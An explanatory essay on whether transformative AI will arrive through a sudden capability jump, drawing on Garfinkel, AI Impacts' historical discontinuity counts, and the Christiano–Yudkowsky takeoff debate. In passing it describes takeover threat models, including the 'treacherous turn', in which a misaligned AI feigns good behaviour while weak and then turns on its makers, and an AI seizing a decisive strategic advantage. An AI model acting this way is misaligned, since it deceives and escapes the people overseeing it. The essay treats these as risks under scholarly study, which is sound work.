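# Whether advanced AI will arrive as a sudden jump, and whether a changed world would make today's safety measures ineffective

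## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers expect it to bring serious dangers, and since the mid-2000s they have argued over what anyone can usefully do about those dangers beforehand. One sceptical position grants that the dangers may be real but doubts that early work on them is worth much. It has two halves. AI will probably improve gradually, so its dangers will turn up first in weak systems, where people can deal with them. And by the time strong systems exist, the world will have changed so much that measures designed today no longer fit it. As a set of premises, the position runs like this:

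1. The early published case for AI safety work assumed that a single system would make a massive jump in ability.
2. Such a jump is unlikely.
3. Without a jump, dangers show themselves in weaker systems, and people can handle them then.
4. Meanwhile technology and institutions change greatly.
5. Measures designed for today's world will fit the later one badly.

The conclusion is that acting now achieves little.

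Premises 1 and 2 remove a reason for acting early, because if no jump is coming, any case for early work that relied on one needs a different basis. Premise 3 is that waiting is safe. Under premises 4 and 5, acting early is futile, whether or not waiting is safe. Someone could believe both that early work is futile and that waiting is dangerous. Premises 1 to 3 and premises 4 and 5 each give the conclusion some support independently, so rebutting one group does not rebut the other.

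Preventive action, or "acting now", is anything people do today to reduce harm from later AI. It includes alignment research, which tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the example of AI-written critiques that helped people notice flaws they were supposed to catch during training. Preventive action also includes testing. OpenAI runs models in secure settings with restricted capabilities to look for behaviour, such as deceiving an operator, that may not yet have appeared in real use. Company policies count as well, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company evaluates a model before release. So do laws and treaties, such as an international agreement on military uses of AI. Training the people who will do this work also counts, for example by encouraging students to take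 doctorates in machine learning.

Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. AI could become transformative before such a system exists.

### Where the jump comes from

Premise 1 is a claim about a body of writing, and it draws most on the work of Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a conference talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) reviewed the published case for expecting AI accidents bad enough to derail civilisation. He found very little such writing: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a handful of shorter pieces. He said the writing varied, but a standard disaster scenario kept recurring.

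In that scenario, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system and any human. Researchers then give it a goal, usually a simple one. The system pursues the goal alone, in ways that violate intentions its designers had but failed to specify. The standard example is a factory owner who tells such a system to maximise paperclip production. The system works out that the best method is to take over the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and nobody is strong enough to stop it.

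In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Garfinkel divided the sudden jump into two. He called the first the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase. In it, AI stays narrow for a long time (self-driving cars, software that reads medical images) and changes the world rather little. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as clever as a person at most things. The second jump takes that system from human level to far beyond it. Its owners can run it on much more computing power, or it can rewrite its own code, become better at AI research, and use that ability to rewrite the code again. Garfinkel complained that the classic writing argues for the second jump at length but treats the first as background. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020)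 named the first hypothesis "sudden emergence" and the second "explosive aftermath", and objected that people tend to assume each depends on the other.

According to Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, several of the central claims in *Superintelligence* rely on a sudden jump. One is that a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower everybody else. That system would have to be much stronger than every other AI system, which is hard to picture if progress is smooth and rivals are just behind it. Another claim is that trial and error cannot solve alignment, since a jump leaves no run of slightly weaker failures to learn from. A third is the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Under gradual progress, clumsier systems would presumably attempt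 the same deception earlier and get caught. As Adamczewski reads the book, its conclusion that catastrophe is a likely outcome rests on the jump.

The assumption also affected what companies did. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a discontinuous moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. If so, the only way to practise for that moment was to treat existing systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially not releasing GPT-2, an early language model.

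### How people defend the other premises

Garfinkel doubted in 2018 that massive jumps were plausible, and referred his audience to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano for the reasons. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from Grace's research group AI Impacts, first treats AGI as just another technology. On that basis, it puts the chance of any particular discontinuity (an advance well above the past trend) quite low. It then considers arguments that AGI is a special case and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

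By August 2025 David Sacks, then White House special adviser for AI and crypto, had publicly taken a position on premise 2. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported his claim that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In his post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced, he said the doomers believed in a "rapid take-off". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and in the version Sacks had in mind, the leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind. He saw the opposite happening, since the leading models had similar benchmark scores and companies overtook one another with each release. He added that "this could change".

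On premise 3, Garfinkel said in the interview that if AI spreads gradually through the economy and government, people will see mild versions of a safety problem before extreme ones, because moderately important systems will fail without destroying the world. Institutions will also have time to form. He compared this to climate change, which people have handled badly, but much better than they would have if the climate had changed overnight. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, goes further in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He expects machine-learning researchers to solve problems properly as they arise, not just patch them in ways that stop working at larger scale. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* traces much of the optimism among researchers like Shah to the beliefs that AGI will come gradually and that people will fix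 problems as they find them.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, has publicly argued for a similar view. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It summarises LeCun as saying that gradual development and countermeasures make catastrophic risks manageable, and contrasts him with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. The two men agree about the current state of the technology and consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements across the debate on extinction risk are likewise mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect.

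Some developers have built premise 3 into their plans. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rests partly on an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data grow. If that holds, the company can test its methods as systems improve, and does not need a method today that would work on an arbitrarily capable system. The plan warns that foresight is still necessary under this assumption.

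Premise 4 follows naturally from the gradual picture. In what Garfinkel calls the "smooth expansion" scenario, AI takes over more tasks each year. By the time one system can do everything a person can, AI may already do most things better than people, and it may have automated large parts of science, begun to inform political decisions and taken over some law enforcement. He thinks that world is very hard to picture concretely. Someone trying to foresee industrial automation would have gone wrong by imagining the same economy with tractors in place of people ploughing fields, since industrialisation also brought railways and tanks. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s.

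Premise 5 draws on Garfinkel's remark about lock-in, meaning decisions that become very hard to reverse. If people fix one aspect of the world while everything else changes dramatically, it is hard to guess what will turn out to be good in the new circumstances. OpenAI concedes something similar when it says that it built revision into its Preparedness Framework so that the document would not stay fixed as particular safety approaches became obsolete.

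People state this conclusion more often in conversation than in published papers. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement who considered the risk of human extinction from AI implausible or thought it gets too much attention. One objection was that human-level AI might be very far off, so putting many resources into safety now could be a mistake. When Trötzmüller asked what to do if it were 20 years away, the answer was to put in a lot of effort, even if success was unlikely. Others denied that a fast takeoff was possible, or expected someone to notice a misbehaving system and switch it off in time.

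Garfinkel and OpenAI together supply most of the argument's premises, but neither draws its conclusion. In 2018, Garfinkel was "fairly optimistic" about safety and governance work. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of a lasting effect, and he thought probably fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with a focus on the very long term. OpenAI holds that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise.

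### Arguments that do without a jump

By the time of Garfinkel's talk, several safety researchers had already stopped basing their arguments on a jump. According to Adamczewski, Christiano and Grace still worried about alignment but no longer assumed a jump. They argued that if companies deploy advanced AI widely before anyone has solved alignment, human values will gradually lose influence, because the systems making most of the decisions will pursue other goals. The gap that matters in this argument is between AI systems and people, whereas in Bostrom's it is between the leading AI and the next best. Other writers relied on neither a jump nor the alignment problem, and worried about malicious use, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Both kinds of worry persist in the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), where experts most often described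 a takeover by misaligned AI, but some stressed extreme inequality, a gradual loss of human power or the collapse of institutions.

Garfinkel called this sort of change "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while the reasons it gives keep changing. That might mean people are learning, but it might also mean that they settled on the conclusion first. He compared it to a "check engine light", a warning to look for motivated reasoning. In the 2020 interview he also described many of the newer arguments as a couple of blog posts, and said he would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending based on those alone.

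People disagree about how much anyone changed their mind. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session, Garfinkel recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier that AGI would emerge suddenly and soon. He wrote that people had even wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning made sense, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. He thought the later shift could not be wholly a response to evidence, because many of the arguments for gradual progress could have been made a decade earlier, and some were. One commenter instead recalled that the main positions were all visible by 2016, that few individuals had moved much, and that newcomers with other views had changed the average.

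One reply to the charge of drift is that many people who gave up the jump still accept the older argument that an AI as good as people at everything, including AI research, would bring extremely fast progress. They doubt that the world will stay more or less normal until that point, so according to this reply, only their confidence in suddenness fell. Critics can also make the opposite charge, that the argument still depends on a jump. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they deny that it requires a system that improves itself at unprecedented speed. Their critic Clara Collier, in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, conceded that she had overstated her original objection, but maintained that the book's scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

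### Gradual progress can still be quick

One half of the sceptical argument concerns the shape of progress, and the other concerns how much the world changes before dangerous systems arrive. Either half could be right without the other. If AI improves slowly for forty years, while governments, industries and military technology all change, and then a laboratory finds a method that takes it far past human ability in a month, today's measures might well be out of date, and there would still have been no warning from weaker systems. If instead each new model is only a little better than the last, but the whole climb takes three years, there would be warnings, with months to act on each. Most laws and government agencies would be much as they were at the start, though AI might have changed much else.

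Shah said in his interview with AI Impacts that people keep calling the gradual case "slow takeoff", but that it is "not necessarily slow in calendar time". Google DeepMind's plan also states explicitly that its continuity assumption concerns progress relative to computing power, research effort and data, not calendar time. If research effort multiplied within a year or two, capabilities could rise sharply in that time without violating the assumption.

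OpenAI has given up the idea that advanced AI will arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but it now expects rapid progress. In a statement OpenAI published in September 2026, the writer expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", from systems that increasingly drive their own development. Whether such jumps would count against premise 2 depends on whether they break the past trend or continue one that was already fast.

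## What counts as a large jump, and how often technologies have made one

People who argue about jumps in AI use "jump" to mean at least four different things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

A *discontinuity*, as before, is a break with the past trend. A *fast climb* is steep progress without a break. If a system has doubled its score every three months for years, its latest score will shock anyone who checks only once a year, even though it was predictable from the earlier scores. A *sudden impact* is an abrupt change in the world that follows from smooth progress in ability. For example, a robot might get slightly cheaper every year but sell very little until it undercuts human wages, when sales would surge. A *runaway lead* is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, held by one developer over everyone else.

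According to AI Impacts, a runaway lead arguably requires a large discontinuity in something. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, makes the weaker claim that a small group or an AI system might take over even without a discontinuity, but with a lower probability. A discontinuity also doesn't guarantee a runaway lead, because rivals may copy the advance within weeks.

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is mostly a claim about discontinuities, and a fast climb is consistent with it.

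### Counting in years of past progress

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the advance arrived:

size of jump in years = (gain since the last data point ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last data point

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses suspension bridges as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 130 years at the earlier rate.

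Suppose an index of AI ability has risen 10 points a year, and a new release gains 60 points, or six years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump is about six years if the previous release came out only weeks before, but five if it came out a year before, because one year of progress was already expected. If sales of the product had been growing 30% a year and grew 30% again in the year of the release, they show no jump, perhaps because customers need time to find uses for the new system, or because the index measures skills that few people pay for. Whether AI has jumped can therefore depend on which measure is used.

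The curve that a researcher fits to the past can matter even more than the choice of metric. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. There is no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts compared it with Royal Navy warships. The Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in their size. But the warships' growth fits a hyperbola better, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It could hardly have been further ahead, since the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about a decade later. No such ships appeared, and by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

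AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets rules that limit this freedom somewhat. Researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow something else. They also don't accept a new, faster trend until its third point, so a single jump doesn't immediately change what they expect next. The method still requires judgement at several steps. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people choose the time window and the metric to fit a story, which hides real breaks in history.

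### Counting in world output

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts presents this alongside a test from Christiano that uses economic growth instead. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

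Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The takeoff is slow only relative to an even faster period that comes later. He expects this order because he thinks very powerful AI will arrive years before AI that can double output in a year.

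The test concerns sudden impact and can give a different answer from a test for discontinuity. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it barely affects total output until it is close to taking over. A commenter on the post worked through an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces about 1% as much as humans do. Total output almost exactly doubles over those four years, and a little growth in human output makes it a full doubling, so this takeoff narrowly qualifies as slow.

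If AI output instead quadruples every year, the takeoff counts as fast. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only half of human output, and total output has grown by about 50% over the preceding four years. The takeoff counts as fast even though AI output has grown at the same rate every year.

Some forecasts don't fit the test. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay ordinary until a catastrophe kills everyone. Output would then never double in a year, so there would be no order of events to compare.

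### What AI Impacts looked for and what it found

AI Impacts spent several years collecting past cases to find out how common discontinuities are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

The researchers asked people on Facebook and Quora for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, offered a bounty for suggestions, and searched for images of graphs showing abrupt changes. They collected around ninety suggestions, but about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. For each technology they investigated, they looked for a metric and historical data on it. For the cotton gin, for instance, they might look at the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day or the cost of cleaning it. They tried to avoid metrics that jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the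 number of live fish in Times Square.

They counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred "large". Many of these were unimpressive because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to justify much confidence in any trend. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Number of jumps |
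|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 (53%) | 88 |
| 100 years or more | 15 (39%) | 39 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 16 (42%) | 20 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 12 (32%) | 14 |

The 14 large robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can produce a jump in several related trends. The events include an Egyptian pyramid, the Great Eastern, two transatlantic telegraph cables and a superconductor. Several famous inventions are not among them, including penicillin, which caused no jump in American syphilis deaths, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which was at most a moderate jump in a very doubtful record. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in an image-recognition contest, show no jump of ten years, though the image record covers only a few years.

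In fifteen of the trends the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors (materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new material brought a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

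### Nuclear explosives

According to Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight by 1940. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Explosives had previously taken roughly a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The figure is still over three thousand years with a linear trend, or with gunpowder left out of the record, so whether this jump counts as large doesn't depend on the choice of curve, as it does for the Great Eastern.

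Whether a technology counts as a large jump depends very much on the metric. AI Impacts also estimated the cost of early nuclear bombs per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Building one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the nine bombs built by the end of a 1946 test series. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and an equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate $5,600. The comparison is rough and favors conventional explosives, because their figures cover only the explosive material and not the rest of a bomb. Still, it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were a breakthrough in explosive power per dollar.

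Nuclear weapons seem to have brought an abrupt change. A commenter on Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued that measuring dollars and tons of TNT leaves out what mattered to the military. Destroying a city by conventional bombing took a campaign, while a nuclear attack needed only one aircraft to get through. He suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead.

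Physics explains much of the jump to nuclear weapons. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and there are no energy sources in between for weapons designers to work through. Christiano thinks this makes the argument for a discontinuity much stronger here than for any other technology. Heavy spending also contributed, with the Manhattan Project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* finds the timing slightly puzzling, because physicists mostly began to think such weapons plausible only from about 1939, and America was spending enormous sums on them within a few years. The prospect of a jump may have attracted the money, since there is no reason to spend a little every year if a small budget would obviously achieve nothing.

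The atomic bomb is the largest discontinuity since 1900 in AI Impacts' collection, but whether it gave America a runaway lead is much less clear. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be enough to dominate everyone else, but that a two-year lead would not. America had a monopoly for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, and didn't use it to subdue the Soviet Union. Several commenters doubted that it could have, because the American arsenal was small, slow bombers would have had to get past jet fighters, and much of the Soviet weapons programme was in unknown places. Others thought that America had the advantage and chose not to use it.

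### The first flight across the Atlantic

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years, at the earlier rate of progress, in how fast an army could get a weapon across the ocean.

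The aircraft themselves had improved step by step. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft gained both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but the extra speed could not affect the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so all of it appeared in the record at once.

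The intercontinental missile made a similar jump in 1957, about 500 years ahead on the same measure. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only reach another continent if it is travelling at thousands of miles an hour when it starts coasting. Grace points out that someone following the improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump.

Even a large jump can have warning signs. The record of Atlantic crossings gave no hint of it, but a record of how far aircraft could fly would have given years of notice. Getting warning of this kind of jump requires tracking the ability that still limits the technology.

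### From the counts to a base rate

Estimates of how common large jumps are depend on whether one counts them by trend, by year or by share of progress. About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump in their recorded history. On average, each trend had one per thousand years. If that rate applied to AI, the chance of one over the next ten years would be about 1% for any one measure of ability. Though rare, large robust jumps made up 14% of the total progress in an average trend, because each one contributed so much.

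For the sceptical argument, the share of progress that came in large jumps seems a better guide than the yearly rate of jumps. If AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of ability, it matters whether developers reach that level in small steps or pass it in the middle of a large jump, but the number of quiet years beforehand makes little difference. Grace puts the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump at around 14%. The yearly rate also includes long stretches of history when little changed and records were poor, and most of the jumps happened after 1800.

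All these figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend, since the researchers went looking for jumps. Even so, the work made Grace think that discontinuities are more common than she had believed. The group's page on AGI cites an "extremely low base rate", but it mentions only about five verified examples and an investigation still under way. The finished investigation supports calling a large jump unlikely, but not treating its probability as negligible.

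### Objections to the sample

AI Impacts acknowledges that it picked trends likely to contain jumps, and it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper limit. It says it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen. It adds that it studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Another objection is that many of the metrics measured things hardly anybody was trying to improve. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War fired a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. The gun was built to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the height was incidental. Such a gun may have been feasible for years before anyone had a reason to build it. AI Impacts' own figures support this. Sixteen of its trends measured what it calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are useful but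 not the main point of the product. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came close to measuring how well a product did its job had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the pattern. When people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements, and there are usually many small ones to find. That would make a jump less likely in AI abilities that companies compete over, and more likely in abilities nobody has been working on. However, this rests on only six trends, and in the nuclear case the measure that changed smoothly, cost per ton, was a poor guide to the weapon's importance.

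Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly in Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever advanced abruptly. He found that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies.

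To compare this with AI Impacts' stricter category, Sempere assumed that a third of his big jumps would prove large and robust on close examination, which means about 10% of technologies would have a large robust jump. For technologies that do have a big jump, he put the chance of one at about 1% a year, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. AI Impacts' figure for trends with at least one large robust jump is 0.2% a year. Sempere's rate is higher partly because he left out the centuries before industrialisation and partly because he counted all big jumps, robust or not. For AI, he suggested a 30% chance of a large robust jump, but said he hadn't reached this number in a principled way.

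His survey chose its cases more fairly than AI Impacts did but measured them less rigorously, relying mostly on his own impressions. He suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. He also thought AI Impacts was too strict, because its robustness test excludes poorly documented jumps such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two studies shared eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust, so his assumption of a third was about right. The researcher added that a broad field such as robotics contains many separate technologies, and a jump in one of them may not matter much. For AI safety, a sudden gain in predicting world politics would be more worrying than one in diagnosing cancer, which seems unconcerning. Sempere's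 rate, like AI Impacts' one-in-three, is for a jump at any point in a technology's history. The chance of one just as AI becomes dangerous must be lower, unless there is some reason for jumps to cluster then.

One commenter on the survey thought it was nearly useless, because almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and archives. He preferred to ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and the way they make decisions. European ships may have improved smoothly for centuries, but their arrival was still abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed over jumps in this way. For example, he counted radar as a jump even though it went through several successively better versions during the Second World War, because governments funded such rapid progress.

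Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes a huge advance look small when the past trend was fast. Another commenter on the survey imagined that the United States had been secretly running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing power for the largest AI systems had been growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap in spending would amount to slightly under four years of progress, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a large jump.

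### Whether AI belongs with ships and explosives

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison between AGI and past technologies. In an online debate with Christiano, Rohin Shah and others, he said that AGIs are mostly like other AGIs and not very much like the aircraft industry, and that he makes little use of base rates. If he had to group AGI with anything, he would choose natural selection and human beings, but he conceded that they provide too little data to work with.

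Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined someone in 1800 who learns from a reliable source that entirely new physics will one day make it possible to build a bomb that can destroy at least a city. A list of record ship and building sizes would barely help this person judge whether the bomb could destroy the whole world, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. He thinks AGI could be similar, because the power of the first one will depend on facts about computing and intelligence that have nothing to do with the modest performance of the first steam engine.

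Shah agreed that known details about a technology should override the base rate. He gave the example of a claim that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her house. Without other information, the claim deserves a probability below 10%, because few people have one. That probability should rise a lot if we learn that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah started at about 5% for a large jump around AGI. He accepted that dependence on entirely new physics would have been a good reason to choose a higher probability for the atomic bomb, but he knew of nothing comparable about AI.

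Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a more practical worry. Many start-ups have a plausible story about how they will transform their industry, usually based on facts about it that outsiders can't easily check. If such a story were enough to set base rates aside, he would have to give each of these companies a better than 5% chance, and most deserve much less.

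Shah's method is close to the one AI Impacts recommends, which is to start from the historical rate and adjust it for what is known about AI. This seems more reasonable than ignoring the history, and it leaves plenty of room for Yudkowsky to be right. Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about whether human-level intelligence involves anything like the step from chemical to nuclear energy. Yudkowsky thinks a step like that separates humans from other animals, while Shah expects AGI to be much like existing AI on a larger scale.

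## Reasons AI might jump without improving itself

Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and other animals is one of several reasons people give for expecting AI to jump even though most technologies don't. People also cite a missing insight, the computing power that companies have already built, and tasks for which AI becomes useful only above a certain level of reliability. All of these reasons could apply even if no AI ever helped to design a better one.

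Yudkowsky was already arguing about this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual progress. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In an online chat in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky criticised the essay section by section, and then he and Christiano questioned each other directly.

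### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in a mind's design can enormously expand its abilities, and that AI developers might come across such a change. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it shaped human brains for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans. The same brains can also do nuclear physics and metallurgy, which none of our ancestors had practised.

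Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build power plants, and a process that improves one thing smoothly can change other things abruptly. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find somewhat useful designs before extremely useful ones. The historical record gives this some support, because jumps were much more common in incidental features of products than in how well the products did their job.

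According to AI Impacts, the reply implies that someone who deliberately optimised animals for human-like success should at some point have been able to produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did human things somewhat worse than humans do. The group also doubts that individual intelligence explains the human advantage. Humans may owe much of it to language, which lets each generation build on what others have discovered. Language models learn from human writing, so they already have access to many of those discoveries and may not get a similar jump later.

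Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because it still produced humans. He argued that designs that general must therefore exist, and that few genetic changes separate them from a chimpanzee. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the one known case of general intelligence. He asked for an actual curve showing how the gains from evolution varied with the amount of selection, and an account of how that curve would differ for human engineers.

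A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepted that such changes probably existed, and said the real question was whether AI developers would fail to find them. This seems the right question. If developers try every simple, powerful change as soon as it becomes possible, the first system to include it will be more general but still weak. If they overlook it for ten years, they will add it to a much stronger system.

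Christiano granted that his reply is a bit weaker for differences among people, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical aptitude than it did with chimpanzees. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was far better than most people at developing technology.

In a follow-up conversation soon afterwards, Christiano and Yudkowsky came no closer to agreement. Christiano expected gradual improvement on anything one could measure, including the ability to do AI research without human help. Yudkowsky thought that beyond some high level of ability things would go "whooosh", as they had when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

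### A missing insight

AI might jump if general intelligence depends on a handful of ideas and a system that lacks even one of them can't do much. Adding the last idea would then produce a system that works well at once. AI Impacts lists some reasons for thinking that intelligence might be this simple, including that evolution found it fairly quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go might be most of what a wide range of other intellectual tasks requires.

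Yudkowsky offered several precedents for a sudden jump. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their successful aeroplane. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He couldn't think of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

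Yudkowsky also gave examples from AI. AlphaGo, a Go program from the laboratory DeepMind, contained little that was new, but he thought it broke the trend in playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. He attributed this to DeepMind being the only group that knew how to combine so many existing ideas.

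Christiano thought these cases had more to do with who had been competing. In his view, individual programmers had written most Go programs until DeepMind, a large laboratory, entered the field. Even so, he put the jump at a few years of progress. A single project may suddenly start working when its team learns of a trick it had missed, but he didn't expect this to happen often at the frontier, where the leading projects have already made the easy gains. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it is close to transforming the world, so that nobody could overtake the whole industry as DeepMind had overtaken the Go programmers.

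He argued similarly that if generality is very useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. He suspected that researchers in 2018 could already have built systems that would learn without limit given enough time, but didn't because such systems would have been far too slow.

Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general systems would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he thought one could infer little from this about what would happen once somebody gave such a system a hundred times more computing power. The system might also start with abilities early humans never had, such as writing code or absorbing huge datasets.

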